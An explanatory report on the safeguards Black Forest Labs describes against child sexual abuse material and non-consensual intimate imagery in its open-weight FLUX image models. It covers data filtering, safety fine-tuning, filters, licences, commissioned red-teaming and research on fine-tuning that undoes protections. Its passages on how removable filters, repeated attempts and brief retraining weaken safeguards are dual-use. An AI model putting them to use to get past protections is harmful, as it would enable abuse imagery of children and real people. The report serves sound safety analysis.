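# Black Forest Labs' safeguards against abuse imagery in its open-weight FLUX models

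## What Black Forest Labs releases and which safeguards it describes

Black Forest Labs is a German-American company that develops FLUX, a family of AI models for generating and editing images. It works from Freiburg and San Francisco. Its team previously helped develop latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion, which brought AI image generation to a wide public. According to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), the company has 100 employees, has raised more than $450 million and was valued at $3.25 billion in December 2025.

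Black Forest Labs sells access to its models through an API, with the pictures made on the company's servers. For several models, it also publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it draws. Anyone who downloads these open weights can run the model at home. In mid-January 2026, the Japanese blogger touch-sp ran two sizes of FLUX.2 [klein] on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card, and the smaller one made a picture in 11 seconds (touch-sp, 2026, *【Diffusers】FLUX.2-kleinが公開されたのでさっそく使ってみる*).

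A person with such a copy can leave out any software that the company ships alongside it. They can also train the model further, often by making a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes what the model generates and takes little computing power to train. Black Forest Labs concedes in *Capable, Open, and Safe*, its February 2026 statement on misuse, that others can deploy its models without its oversight and modify them for purposes it never authorised, and that nobody can fully withdraw the copies if a weakness comes to light after release.

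The statement is mainly about two harms, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). CSAM includes synthetic images where the law covers them. NCII means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. An image model can in principle produce either from text alone (text-to-image) or from text plus one or more uploaded pictures (image-to-image). Image-to-image matters especially for NCII because an ordinary photograph supplies the likeness of someone who was not in the model's training data.

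### The open releases

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 when the company launched publicly in August 2024. Its main open releases since then have added image editing, and the recent ones are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

| Open release | Date | What it does | Licence on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | Text-to-image | FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License |
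| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 2025 | Generation and editing | FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | Generation and editing | FLUX [dev] Non-Commercial License |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | January 2026 | Generation and editing | FLUX Non-Commercial License |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | January 2026 | Generation and editing | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 15 October 2026 | Generation and editing | FLUX Kommunity License |

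The labels 4B and 9B give the number of parameters in billions. FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion. Each [klein] size comes in a base version, which suits further training, and a distilled version, which needs fewer steps per image. In its model index, Black Forest Labs now treats the FLUX.1 generation as superseded and advises against using it for new projects, but this doesn't affect the copies people already have.

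Black Forest Labs does not publicly release the weights of some of its models. The newest, presented on 3 December 2026 in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (Black Forest Labs, 2026), runs through the API, and businesses that want the weights must buy a licence. "Open weights" also does not mean open source in the usual sense. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists no training code or data sheet for FLUX.2 [dev], and notes that the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, has not approved the model's licence.

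The company describes its safeguards most fully in the model card for FLUX.2 [klein], the description it publishes alongside the weights. The safeguards range from measures applied to the training data to the handling of takedown requests. Because anyone can copy the model, the effectiveness of each safeguard depends largely on where it is applied. Every copy of the weights retains the effects of training, and removing them requires further training or some other change to the model. A separate program works only if someone runs it, and a contract clause works only if someone complies with it.

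### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data shapes the model's weights, because the model learns only from the pictures that remain. In the FLUX.2 [klein] card, Black Forest Labs says it filters multiple categories of "not safe for work" content and known CSAM from the data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. In the February statement, the company describes the "not safe for work" content as nude and pornographic material. It does not list the categories, name the software that sorts pictures into them or say how much it removed.

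Preventing NCII is a purpose of Black Forest Labs' filtering, but NCII is not on the list of things filtered. No image classifier can pick out NCII as such, because a nude photograph that its subject chose to publish and one that a former partner leaked may look exactly alike. A developer can instead remove nudity in general and hope that a model with little exposure to it will draw it badly. Black Forest Labs gives a related reason for filtering lawful material. A user might draw out harmful features that the model learned directly from its data, or might combine features that are each lawful into an unlawful whole. Removing only illegal pictures would not address the second possibility. The company's documents contain no experiments that test whether the filtering achieves its purpose.

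To identify known CSAM, Black Forest Labs relies on the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. The company became a member in March 2025, which gave it access to a list of more than 2.7 million hashes, according to the IWF's announcement (2025). A hash is a short code that a program computes from an image file, and the same image always yields the same code. To screen a training collection, a developer computes the hash of every picture and discards those whose hashes are on the list. Nobody at the company has to look at the known abuse images or keep copies for comparison, which would itself be a crime in many countries.

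Hash matching can find only copies of images already on the list, and a hash is added only after somebody has found an image and established what it shows. It therefore misses photographs that no analyst has seen and newly generated synthetic images. Some kinds of hash still match a copy that has been resized or recompressed, but none recognises a new picture by its content. Catching unknown CSAM takes a classifier that judges what an image depicts, and classifiers make errors. In the FLUX cards, the company claims only to filter *known* CSAM, so the claim does not cover images that have yet to be identified.

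The cards differ on where in training this screening took place. NVIDIA, which hosts FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], reprints the company's description of that model's safeguards. There, "not safe for work" filtering applies to the pre-training data, while the work with the IWF concerns known CSAM in post-training data, the much smaller set used for later adjustments. In the [klein] card, Black Forest Labs lists both under pre-training and describes filtering known CSAM from "the training data" without restriction. As described, the CSAM filtering is broader, since a model sees most of its images in pre-training. Timing may explain the change, though the company gives no reason. It joined the IWF in March 2025 and dated its Kontext paper 29 May 2025, by which time that model's pre-training may well have been over. FLUX.1 came out seven months before the company joined, so any screening of its data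 did not depend on IWF membership.

Legally required disclosures add little. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data on an official form. The form's section on illegal content lists blacklists, keywords and model-based classifiers as examples of measures and names CSAM as a particular concern, but does not require providers to reveal trade secrets. In that section, Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers FLUX 3, states in one sentence that the company follows applicable laws and best practices to remove illegal or harmful content through preprocessing, deduplication and filtering, then links to a policy page. The section mentions neither hash matching nor the IWF. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which Californian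 law requires, is just as general.

According to the European summary, Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 on more than a billion images. It ran no web crawlers of its own but acquired data from third parties, many of them under confidential agreements. It also used output from its earlier FLUX models and may have used data from users' interactions with its API unless they opted out. Any of these sources, including customers' uploads, could bring unlawful images into training, so a filter has to cover them all.

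The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades such summaries. AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026) gives this one 76.16% for transparency, a B, and 59.42% for usefulness, a C. The section on data processing scored far lower, with 16.67 out of 100 for completeness and 21.74 for usefulness. That section also covers how the company respects copyright holders' opt-outs, so its scores don't apply to the filtering of illegal content alone. The scores also measure disclosure, and an outsider with only the summary could not tell whether a company filtered poorly or filtered carefully and described it badly.

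### Safety fine-tuning and testing

Black Forest Labs adjusts the model's behaviour in post-training, the stage after pre-training. It reports multiple rounds of fine-tuning against abuse through text-to-image and image-to-image requests. It describes the technique only in outline, as training that inhibits certain behaviours and suppresses certain concepts so that a prompt or uploaded photograph that would otherwise produce CSAM or NCII produces something else. Like the effect of data filtering, this safeguard is in the weights, so a user cannot remove it by deleting a file.

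A user can, however, keep training the models. In the same card, the company recommends the 4B base version for fine-tuning and for making LoRAs, and Hugging Face, the platform that distributes the weights, counted roughly 229,000 downloads of that version in a single month. Artists and researchers are drawn to the base models because they can change them, but any safety measure inside the models has to withstand such changes. Black Forest Labs expects its own fine-tuning to raise the expertise, data and computing power that an abuser needs, and acknowledges that its evaluation did not measure this directly.

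Black Forest Labs also has its models tested alongside the fine-tuning. It uses the results to train the models further and to help decide whether to release them, but testing doesn't itself add a safeguard to the weights or to the software that users run. According to a description reprinted by NVIDIA, outside testers examined 21 checkpoints of Kontext, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its development. For FLUX.2, the company hired the firm Cinder to try to generate CSAM and NCII with each of the five open-weight models before release. The company reports that these attempts succeeded far less often than they did with rival open models.

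### Filters on prompts and pictures

An inference filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or what comes out of it. It may block a prompt, refuse an uploaded photo or withhold a finished image. Because the filter is not part of the model's weights, the model generates the same images with or without it.

On the company's own servers, users can get around the filter only by deceiving it. For the API version of Kontext, the filters for CSAM and NCII came from Hive, a specialist company. According to NVIDIA's page, developers could not adjust or remove these filters, but they could loosen those for other categories such as gore. For FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs lists its own filters and others from Hive and Microsoft, and says it may apply several to the prompt, the upload and the output.

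The FLUX.2 [klein] repository includes filters, separate from the model weights, for "not safe for work" and protected content in inputs and outputs. The non-commercial licence for the 9B versions requires users to apply filters or manual review. The licence for the 4B versions places no such duty on someone who runs the model at home, and the company only encourages deployers to filter or review content. NVIDIA, for example, lists its own separate guardrail software with the 4B model that it hosts.

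Even the stricter rule, Section 2(e) of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, lets users either maintain content filters or have the output reviewed for unlawful content before they distribute or display it. A user who chose review and kept every image private would therefore not have to check any of them, although making an unlawful image would still breach another clause.

### Signatures and watermarks

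Provenance measures apply after an image has been generated and are meant to let a platform, an investigator or a viewer establish that a machine made it. C2PA metadata, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a record of how the image was made, attached to the image file. The record is cryptographically signed, so software can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. Its weakness is that it can be separated from the image, since a screenshot copies the image without the record.

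To add a pixel-layer watermark, a program changes an image's pixel values too slightly for the eye to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find later. Because the mark is part of the picture, it can survive copying that strips metadata.

Black Forest Labs adds signed C2PA metadata to pictures that users download from its FLUX.2 [klein] API. The open repository's code for running the model includes only an example of pixel-layer watermarking and links to the C2PA standard, which other developers may implement if they wish. Both methods operate outside the weights, after the model has generated the picture, so a user who controls the code can skip them. The non-commercial licence requires users to disclose that AI made an image only as far as the applicable law does. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026) prohibits removing C2PA credentials or watermarks and distributing tools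 for doing so, but this ban does not oblige anyone to add them.

### Licences

The non-commercial licence is the company's most detailed set of rules for people who download weights. Under section 4 of version 2.1, they may not generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images, circumvent any protection that the company uses with the model, or "enable functionality disabled by FLUX Model". The last phrase appears to cover reversing safety fine-tuning. The same restrictions apply to derivatives, which the licence defines broadly enough to include fine-tuned versions and very probably LoRAs. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include the licence. A breach ends the licence automatically, and the user must then stop using the model.

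Businesses that want to run a [dev] model in their own products sign different terms. The June 2025 version of Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) gives customers the same choice between filters and review, and requires them to report how many images they generate and to delete a model if the company tells them to. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* also require customers to filter or review. The deletion clause is the closest that any of these documents comes to a recall, but it applies to paying customers, who are probably the least likely to make abuse imagery in secret.

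The 4B models are licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows use, modification and resale and has no list of forbidden purposes. Under out-of-scope use, the 4B card forbids using the model to exploit minors or create NCII, but Black Forest Labs adds directly below that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence. The prohibitions therefore seem to have little contractual force, and a Black Forest Labs help page, *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026), describes the 4B model's terms for commercial use as "fully open, no restrictions". The company's general Usage Policy forbids CSAM, NCII and realistic sexual depictions of real people without documented consent. By its wording, the policy applies to anyone who uses any FLUX model or a modified version of one, but it is doubtful how far it binds somebody who took the weights under Apache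 2.0. Criminal law applies to that person in any case.

So the contractual protection is weakest for the smallest [klein] models, the 4B ones, which are also the easiest to run at home. Black Forest Labs released them under Apache 2.0 after the final round of outside testing and cites the results as grounds for doing so. For these models, it relies mostly on safeguards built into the weights.

### Monitoring and takedown requests

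After release, the remaining safeguards are monitoring and responding to abuse, which also happen outside the weights. Black Forest Labs says it looks for patterns of abuse on its own service and among outside developers, sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, escalates those requests where necessary, and may ban offenders. It has an email address for reports and a reporting relationship with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. It does not say how many requests were sent, models removed or users banned.

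Black Forest Labs can see the requests sent to its own service, but when someone runs a model on their own computer, it can act only after an image, a modified model or a complaint appears publicly. According to the Kontext description on NVIDIA's page, the company may contact known deployers at random to verify that they have filters or manual review in place. The FLUX.2 [klein] card has no such provision.

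### FLUX 3 Image Klein

The latest open image model continues the move towards models that run on small machines. It has 5.6 billion parameters, runs on graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory, and accepts up to ten reference pictures at once. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes the base version as built for fine-tuning, with support for LoRA training in two common software packages at launch.

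The company describes familiar safeguards for this model. movetheneedle.news reports that Black Forest Labs says it filtered the training data, applied targeted safety training and had Cinder evaluate both the base and the distilled version. The weights are released under the new FLUX Kommunity License, so the filter-or-review duty in the older non-commercial licence may not apply. In its index, the company also advertises paid licences for businesses that want to self-host the model, which suggests that the Kommunity License does not cover every commercial use.

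## Adversarial testing before release

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make a model produce forbidden output. The usual measure is the violative rate, the share of test prompts that produce such output. Black Forest Labs has hired outside firms to red-team its models since at least 2025. It gave no figures for the tests of FLUX.1 Kontext, but it published the test design and some relative results for FLUX.2.

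### Kontext and the ActiveFence sprints

The 21 Kontext checkpoints came from two models, the open [dev] and the API-only [pro]. The testers tried text prompts with and without uploaded images, and a final evaluation covered the versions proposed for release. In the description that NVIDIA reprints, Black Forest Labs reports "very high resilience" for both models and higher resilience for [dev] than for similar open models. It approved both releases based on these findings. The company doesn't name the testers or the models it used for comparison. It also gives no violative rate, so "very high" could mean one failure in fifty prompts or one in five thousand.

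ActiveFence's undated case study, *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming*, describes the firm's own work for Black Forest Labs. Its specialists write hundreds of prompts by hand and try them on FLUX in short sprints before major updates and launches. Checkpoints that had not yet been through safety fine-tuning were susceptible to requests for explicit images and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and Black Forest Labs used the findings to retrain its models. ActiveFence does not say which FLUX models it tested, so it may or may not be the unnamed tester of Kontext.

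The case study is marketing material and gives no failure rates from before or after the retraining. It reports that testers found critical risks in every sprint. Either earlier rounds missed some weaknesses or new versions of the model introduced new ones, and in both cases a single clean round of testing would be weak grounds for confidence.

### Cinder's tests of FLUX.2

In its February 2026 statement, Black Forest Labs reports that it commissioned tests from Cinder using about 3,800 text-to-image and image-to-image prompts aimed at CSAM and NCII. Cinder requested forbidden content openly in some prompts and disguised the request or approached it indirectly in others. In the image-to-image tests, Cinder supplied one or more pictures and asked the model to alter or combine them.

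Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints, so it could track the models' behaviour through safety fine-tuning and distillation. Because distillation is further training, it could in principle weaken the effects of the fine-tuning.

Human labellers judged the resulting pictures. For potential NCII, they considered whether the picture showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded pictures or general knowledge. For potential CSAM, they considered age, nudity and other sexual or abusive features, in line with legal definitions. They also noted how a model avoided producing a forbidden picture, for instance by ignoring the prompt or cropping the image, and the company used these notes to refine its fine-tuning. Judgements about age and likeness are often uncertain, and the company does not report how often labellers agreed.

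According to Black Forest Labs, its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, including some that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance developed or funded. Post-training reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The company does not say which models had the smallest and largest reductions, or how much safety training the earlier checkpoints had received.

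The small [klein] models had the fewest vulnerabilities. Black Forest Labs stresses this result because it expects people to run these models at home more than the others, but it does not explain what caused it. Safety training may have worked better on the small models, or they may be worse at carrying out the complicated requests in the test.

Later evaluations with Cinder suggested that standard moderation could remove nearly all of the remaining vulnerabilities. This helps businesses that moderate their services, but it doesn't prevent abuse of private copies run without filters.

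### What the tenfold figure leaves out

The company's chart shows each model's violative rate relative to that of Hunyuan Image 3.0, the most vulnerable model in the comparison. It does not give Hunyuan's rate, so readers cannot calculate any model's absolute rate from the chart. A model with a tenth of Hunyuan's rate would produce forbidden output for 5% of the prompts if Hunyuan did so for 50%, but for only 0.5% if Hunyuan did so for 5%.

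Even an absolute rate would depend on the mix of prompts, since more skilful attacks raise it. Black Forest Labs also combines CSAM with NCII and text-to-image with image-to-image in its headline result, so a low overall rate could hide a higher one for edits of uploaded photographs, for example. Models that could do only one kind of task were tested only with that kind of attack, so the chart does not compare every model on the same prompts.

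It is also unclear whether each model received all 3,800 prompts or whether that was the total for the exercise. If it was the total, each checkpoint may have received only a few hundred prompts, too few to measure a low violative rate precisely. A model with a true violative rate of 1% would produce no failures on 300 independent prompts about 5% of the time. The company publishes no margins of error.

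Black Forest Labs also had an advantage over its rivals. According to the FLUX.2 [klein] card, it used feedback from earlier rounds of outside testing to fine-tune the models further for safety before the final evaluation. As far as the company reports, the rival developers had no such chance. The company does not say whether the final prompts were new. If they repeated or closely resembled the earlier ones, the result would partly reflect practice on the test and would overstate how well the models resist unfamiliar attacks.

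Black Forest Labs paid for the tests, set their scope and reported the results. The results may still be accurate, and the company had a practical reason to want real weaknesses found, since it could not recall the weights after release. But it chose what to publish, and its descriptions are too general for outsiders to repeat the tests. It has good reason to withhold the prompts, which abusers could use, but it could release absolute rates for each model and type of attack without helping them.

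### Marginal risk and the decision to release

Black Forest Labs had Cinder run the same evaluation on rival models to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Anyone determined to make abuse imagery can already download other open models, so the argument is that publishing FLUX.2 gives them little new if it is harder to misuse than those models. The company applied this reasoning to all five models.

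The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a new model's usefulness to an abuser depends on more than its resistance to prompts. A model that refuses more often may still be more useful to an abuser if it runs on a cheaper computer, edits photographs more convincingly or is easier to retrain. Black Forest Labs advertises the [klein] models for their speed, editing and suitability for fine-tuning on limited hardware. The chart shows violative rates alongside a score for general text-to-image performance, but that score does not measure editing, hardware needs or ease of retraining.

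A model can look safe when compared with badly protected rivals while still failing often, and if every developer judged safety this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Black Forest Labs names no absolute violative rate that would have led it to withhold a model. A low marginal risk also does not mean that abuse will fall, because people who find FLUX.2 difficult to misuse can use a rival model.

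### Repeated attempts

Someone running a model at home can try again after a failure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each attempt has the same chance *r* of producing forbidden output and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If the violative rate *r* is 10%, the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts is 65%. If *r* is 1%, the chance is only about 10% in 10 attempts but 63% in 100. Reducing *r* from 10% to 1% raises the average number of attempts needed for a success, 1/*r*, from 10 to 100, but someone who keeps trying can still succeed.

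How much of an obstacle this is depends on how long each attempt takes. A Japanese blogger measured 11 seconds per picture for the smaller [klein] model on a home computer, a speed at which 100 attempts take about 18 minutes. The operator of a hosted service could notice 100 such requests and ban the customer, but nobody monitors requests on a private machine.

Real attempts are not independent, so the chance of success may be lower or higher than calculated. If a model has never learned to draw something, repeating a prompt may fail every time. An average rate of 1% could mean that one prompt in a hundred nearly always works and the rest never do, so an abuser would have to vary the request. But people learn from their failures, and they can reuse and share a prompt that works. The calculation shows how quickly small chances add up, and is not an estimate of the risk from FLUX.2, whose violative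 rate the company has not published.

### Modified models

Cinder's published results cover only the models as Black Forest Labs made them, not fine-tuning or LoRAs, as the company acknowledges. It expects modifying FLUX.2 for abuse to be harder than modifying other models, since an abuser would have to train the unsafe behaviour into it. It adds that Hugging Face and CivitAI, another website that hosts models and LoRAs, are getting better at moderating unlawful uploads.

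Neither point fills the gap in the tests, which did not measure how much training it takes to undo the safeguards. A model could refuse nearly every prompt in Cinder's set and still change its behaviour after brief training. Moderation on hosting sites limits how far a harmful LoRA spreads, but has no effect on one that its maker keeps or shares privately.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, takes a similar view of testing in general. AISI warns in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, and that offenders will keep trying to misuse released models, particularly open-weight ones that run locally.

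### Legal limits on testing for CSAM

Testing for CSAM raises a legal problem that most other safety testing does not. In Britain, making or possessing such material is a crime even if it is entirely AI-generated, so a tester who finds a weakness by producing an image may commit an offence. According to AISI, developers and child protection organisations cannot test directly whether a model will produce CSAM, and most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". For example, a developer can test whether a model generates adult nudity and infer part of the risk from the result.

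Testing for NCII is somewhat different legally, because testers can use photographs of consenting adults. Even so, the UK Home Office wrote in its November 2025 *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that the law either blocked companies from testing for CSAM, NCII and extreme pornography or exposed them to significant legal risk. It concluded that developers could not tell when safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

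Black Forest Labs says that Cinder's labellers classified pictures as "potential CSAM", but does not say which country they worked in, what legal arrangements covered them or what happened to the pictures. ActiveFence stored all its test outputs in Amazon's cloud to compare sprints, and does not discuss how it handled any unlawful ones. If testers avoided the most direct attempts for legal reasons, the violative rate for CSAM would partly measure how often the models produced something milder than CSAM.

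Britain has begun to create an exception. The government's original bill provided for authorised testing of CSAM generators. In November 2025, ministers widened the plan to cover NCII, extreme pornography and other child abuse content, such as advice on grooming (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF.

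Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows a minister to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences. The tests may examine whether a technology can produce prohibited material or whether somebody made or adapted it for that purpose. This wording could cover both the original FLUX models and altered versions, including the kind of modification that Cinder's evaluation could not measure.

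Before anyone may test under the section, the minister must make regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and then authorise particular testers. The government does not appear to have made any regulations by early December 2026, so testers cannot yet rely on the new defence. In the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers said that AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could become authorised testers. AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations, under conditions meant to prevent leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing. A British authorisation would not change the law in Germany or the United States, where Black Forest Labs has its offices.

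## Training experiments on data filtering and later fine-tuning

Cinder's tests could not isolate the effect of filtering the training data, because that would take a second model trained without the filter. They also didn't show how well the safeguards survive further training. Two research groups have studied both questions by training their own models, on a smaller scale than FLUX.2 and without illegal images.

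### Why filtering might work, and why it might not

Filtering nudity out of the training data may have an advantage over safety fine-tuning. Filtering is meant to keep a model from learning to draw nudity, whereas fine-tuning suppresses an ability the model already has and may not remove it.

An image model can generate things that were not in its training data by combining things that were. If the data included astronauts and horses, the model can put an astronaut on a horse. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) applies this argument to CSAM. US law defines CSAM by two features, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and a model may combine them even if no training image contained both. A developer therefore has to remove not only CSAM from the training data, but also either sexual content or images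 of children.

Black Forest Labs filters nude and pornographic pictures and known CSAM from its training data, but mentions no filter for ordinary pictures of children. For NCII, it had little choice but to filter sexual content, because the victim's likeness often comes from an uploaded photograph, which no training filter can remove. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 had earlier left out pictures that a classifier scored as likely to be explicit, but Creţu and colleagues note that later studies still obtained sexually explicit images from the model.

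Filtering also controls only what a model learns before release. Anyone who has the weights can supply the missing examples afterwards.

### Training with more and fewer unsafe images

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unsafe images in the training data affect a model. Black Forest Labs employs Friedrich and provided some of the computing power, so it has a stake in the subject, though the results are not especially favorable to filtering.

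The researchers trained versions of PRX, an image model with 1.2 billion parameters, using a collection of 7.94 million AI-generated pictures, many of them from FLUX models. A classifier called LlavaGuard marked 96,000 of the pictures, or 1.2%, as unsafe, in nine categories that include nudity, sexual content, violence, hate and weapons. The researchers trained one model on the whole collection and another on the collection without the unsafe pictures. For two more models, they duplicated unsafe pictures until these made up 5% or 9.6% of the total. They gave each model the same 10,000 prompts, 9,000 adversarial and 1,000 harmless, and used LlavaGuard to judge the results.

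| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Adversarial prompts only | Harmless prompts only | All prompts, after fine-tuning on safe images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% | 32.2% |

Training on more unsafe images led to more unsafe output, but only on prompts meant to elicit it. On harmless prompts, about 1% of each model's output was unsafe, so someone who used only such prompts would not notice whether the developer had filtered the data.

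Removing the last few unsafe pictures reduced unsafe output the most per picture removed. Cutting their share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than one percentage point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered it by four points. A filter that misses many unsafe pictures may therefore achieve little. The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than the number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a smaller collection of 1 million, unsafe output was 26.2% instead of 20.6%.

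Nudity and sexual content were the categories most sensitive to the training data, which is encouraging for Black Forest Labs, which filters both. When the researchers removed the unsafe 1.2% of the training data, the share of generated pictures classed as nudity fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Standard measures of image quality and of how well pictures match their prompts showed no loss.

Because training involves chance, the researchers trained five models with the filter and five without, and tested each five times. Unsafe output ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% with the filter and from 20.6% to 22.9% without it. The ranges don't overlap, so the filter very probably reduced unsafe output, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

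### Why some unsafe output remains

Even with no flagged pictures in the training data, about one output in six was unsafe. LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe pictures, so Friedrich and colleagues trained another model only on pictures that four classifiers all accepted. The rate was still 13.6%. They also tested whether AI-generated training pictures caused the unsafe outputs, but a model trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs had a higher rate, 23.1%. A model trained on 769,000 filtered AI-generated pictures had a rate of 15.3%, so the smaller number of photographs does not explain the higher rate.

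Part of the problem is the text encoder, which translates a prompt into numbers for the image generator. Developers often take it ready-made, so filtering their training images does not change what it has learned. With SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to disregard unsafe content, the rate dropped to 9.6%. The researchers suspect that much of the rest comes from the image generator's ability to compose unsafe pictures from safe ones. They inferred this by ruling out alternatives and did not show the model combining particular concepts, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

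They also tested repeated attempts by generating 16 pictures from each of 256 prompts with a filtered model. About 16% of the pictures were unsafe. If every attempt had the same chance of being unsafe, 93% of the prompts would have produced at least one unsafe picture, but only 43% did. Repeating a prompt therefore helps an abuser less than the 16% average suggests, although changing the prompt may still work.

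### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Fine-tuning the models on about 3,100 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had judged safe, increased unsafe output in every model (last column of the table). The filtered model remained the safest, but its unsafe output rose the most among the models trained on the full-sized collections.

After the extra training, the filtered model's lead over the model trained on the original collection shrank from 4.0 percentage points to 1.3, less than the difference between filtered models that started from different random seeds. Most of the practical benefit was lost, although nobody had tried to remove it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the models more capable and their pictures, including unsafe ones, more realistic.

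These percentages are not estimates for FLUX or for abuse imagery. "Unsafe" here covers weapons and disasters as well as nudity, and software made the judgements. The researchers could not legally train or test on CSAM, and they also left out NCII. The experiments used PRX without the safety fine-tuning that Black Forest Labs gives its own models. A version of PRX three times as large gave similar results but is still far smaller than FLUX.2 [dev].

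### Filtering out children

Creţu and colleagues, whose study appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, tested removing images of children from training data. Child safety organisations such as Thorn recommend this for collections that contain adult sexual content. The study measured how well software finds what it is supposed to remove and how easily later training restores what was removed. Both matter for any filter, but the study did not measure Black Forest Labs' filter, because the company describes removing the adult content instead.

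To define success, the researchers use a security game, a device from cryptography. An imaginary attacker may first adapt the model, then chooses a prompt and generates a picture. The attacker wins if the picture shows what they wanted, which can include a particular age, style or likeness. The researchers measure difficulty by *Q*, the smallest number of attempts that gives, say, a 95% chance of at least one win, and calculate it with the formula for independent attempts given earlier. The defence holds against that attacker if

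*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q* ≥ *t*_max

where *t*₁ is the time it takes to adapt the model, *t*₂ is the time to generate and check one picture, and *t*_max is a period that the developer considers long enough, such as 20 years. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can concentrate on making *Q* very large. With open weights, an attacker can also change the model, so the researchers argue that adapting it should take about as much effort as training one from scratch.

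Generating CSAM would have been illegal, so the researchers used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. This stand-in also combines two concepts, and the researchers filtered only one of them, children, out of the training data. They trained Stable Diffusion 1-type models on datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, with and without the filter, and recruited people to judge the output.

The best of more than 20 ways to detect children in pictures and captions found 94% of the pictures with children but wrongly flagged 35% of those without. After filtering, an estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger.

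An attacker who only wrote prompts needed between 7 and 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, depending on the collection and the prompting strategy. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) estimates that filtering adds about ten prompts at most. Children generated by filtered models also looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models.

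Fine-tuning removed most of even this protection. After 16 minutes of further training on one graphics card, with 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, though the children still looked about three years older. When the researchers trained the models to reproduce a particular child's likeness, filtering made no statistically significant difference, but that test was small and relied on five raters.

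A better detector would not have solved the problem. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained before the Pokémon character Sprigatito appeared. No prompt they tried produced Sprigatito. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, it produced Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. Complete filtering may therefore stop people from generating a concept by prompting, but not by fine-tuning. It may not even stop them from prompting for nudity, which is probably easier to approximate from related pictures than an invented cartoon animal.

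Filtering out children also had side effects. Overall quality scores barely changed, but the filtered models drew older women when asked for a mother, and one became worse at drawing playgrounds. Friedrich and colleagues found no loss of quality, but they relied on similarly broad scores, so they could have missed narrow side effects of filtering.

### How well suppression lasts

No published experiment appears to test how much training it takes to undo Black Forest Labs' safety fine-tuning, but researchers have tested other ways of suppressing unsafe concepts in image models.

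Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, applied 11 suppression methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned the resulting models on harmless images. Many became less safe while their image quality held steady or improved, so a developer who checked only quality would miss the change. When the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights, the methods scored from 0.15 to 0.98, with higher scores meaning more durable suppression. Six of the 11 scored higher when the researchers trained a LoRA instead.

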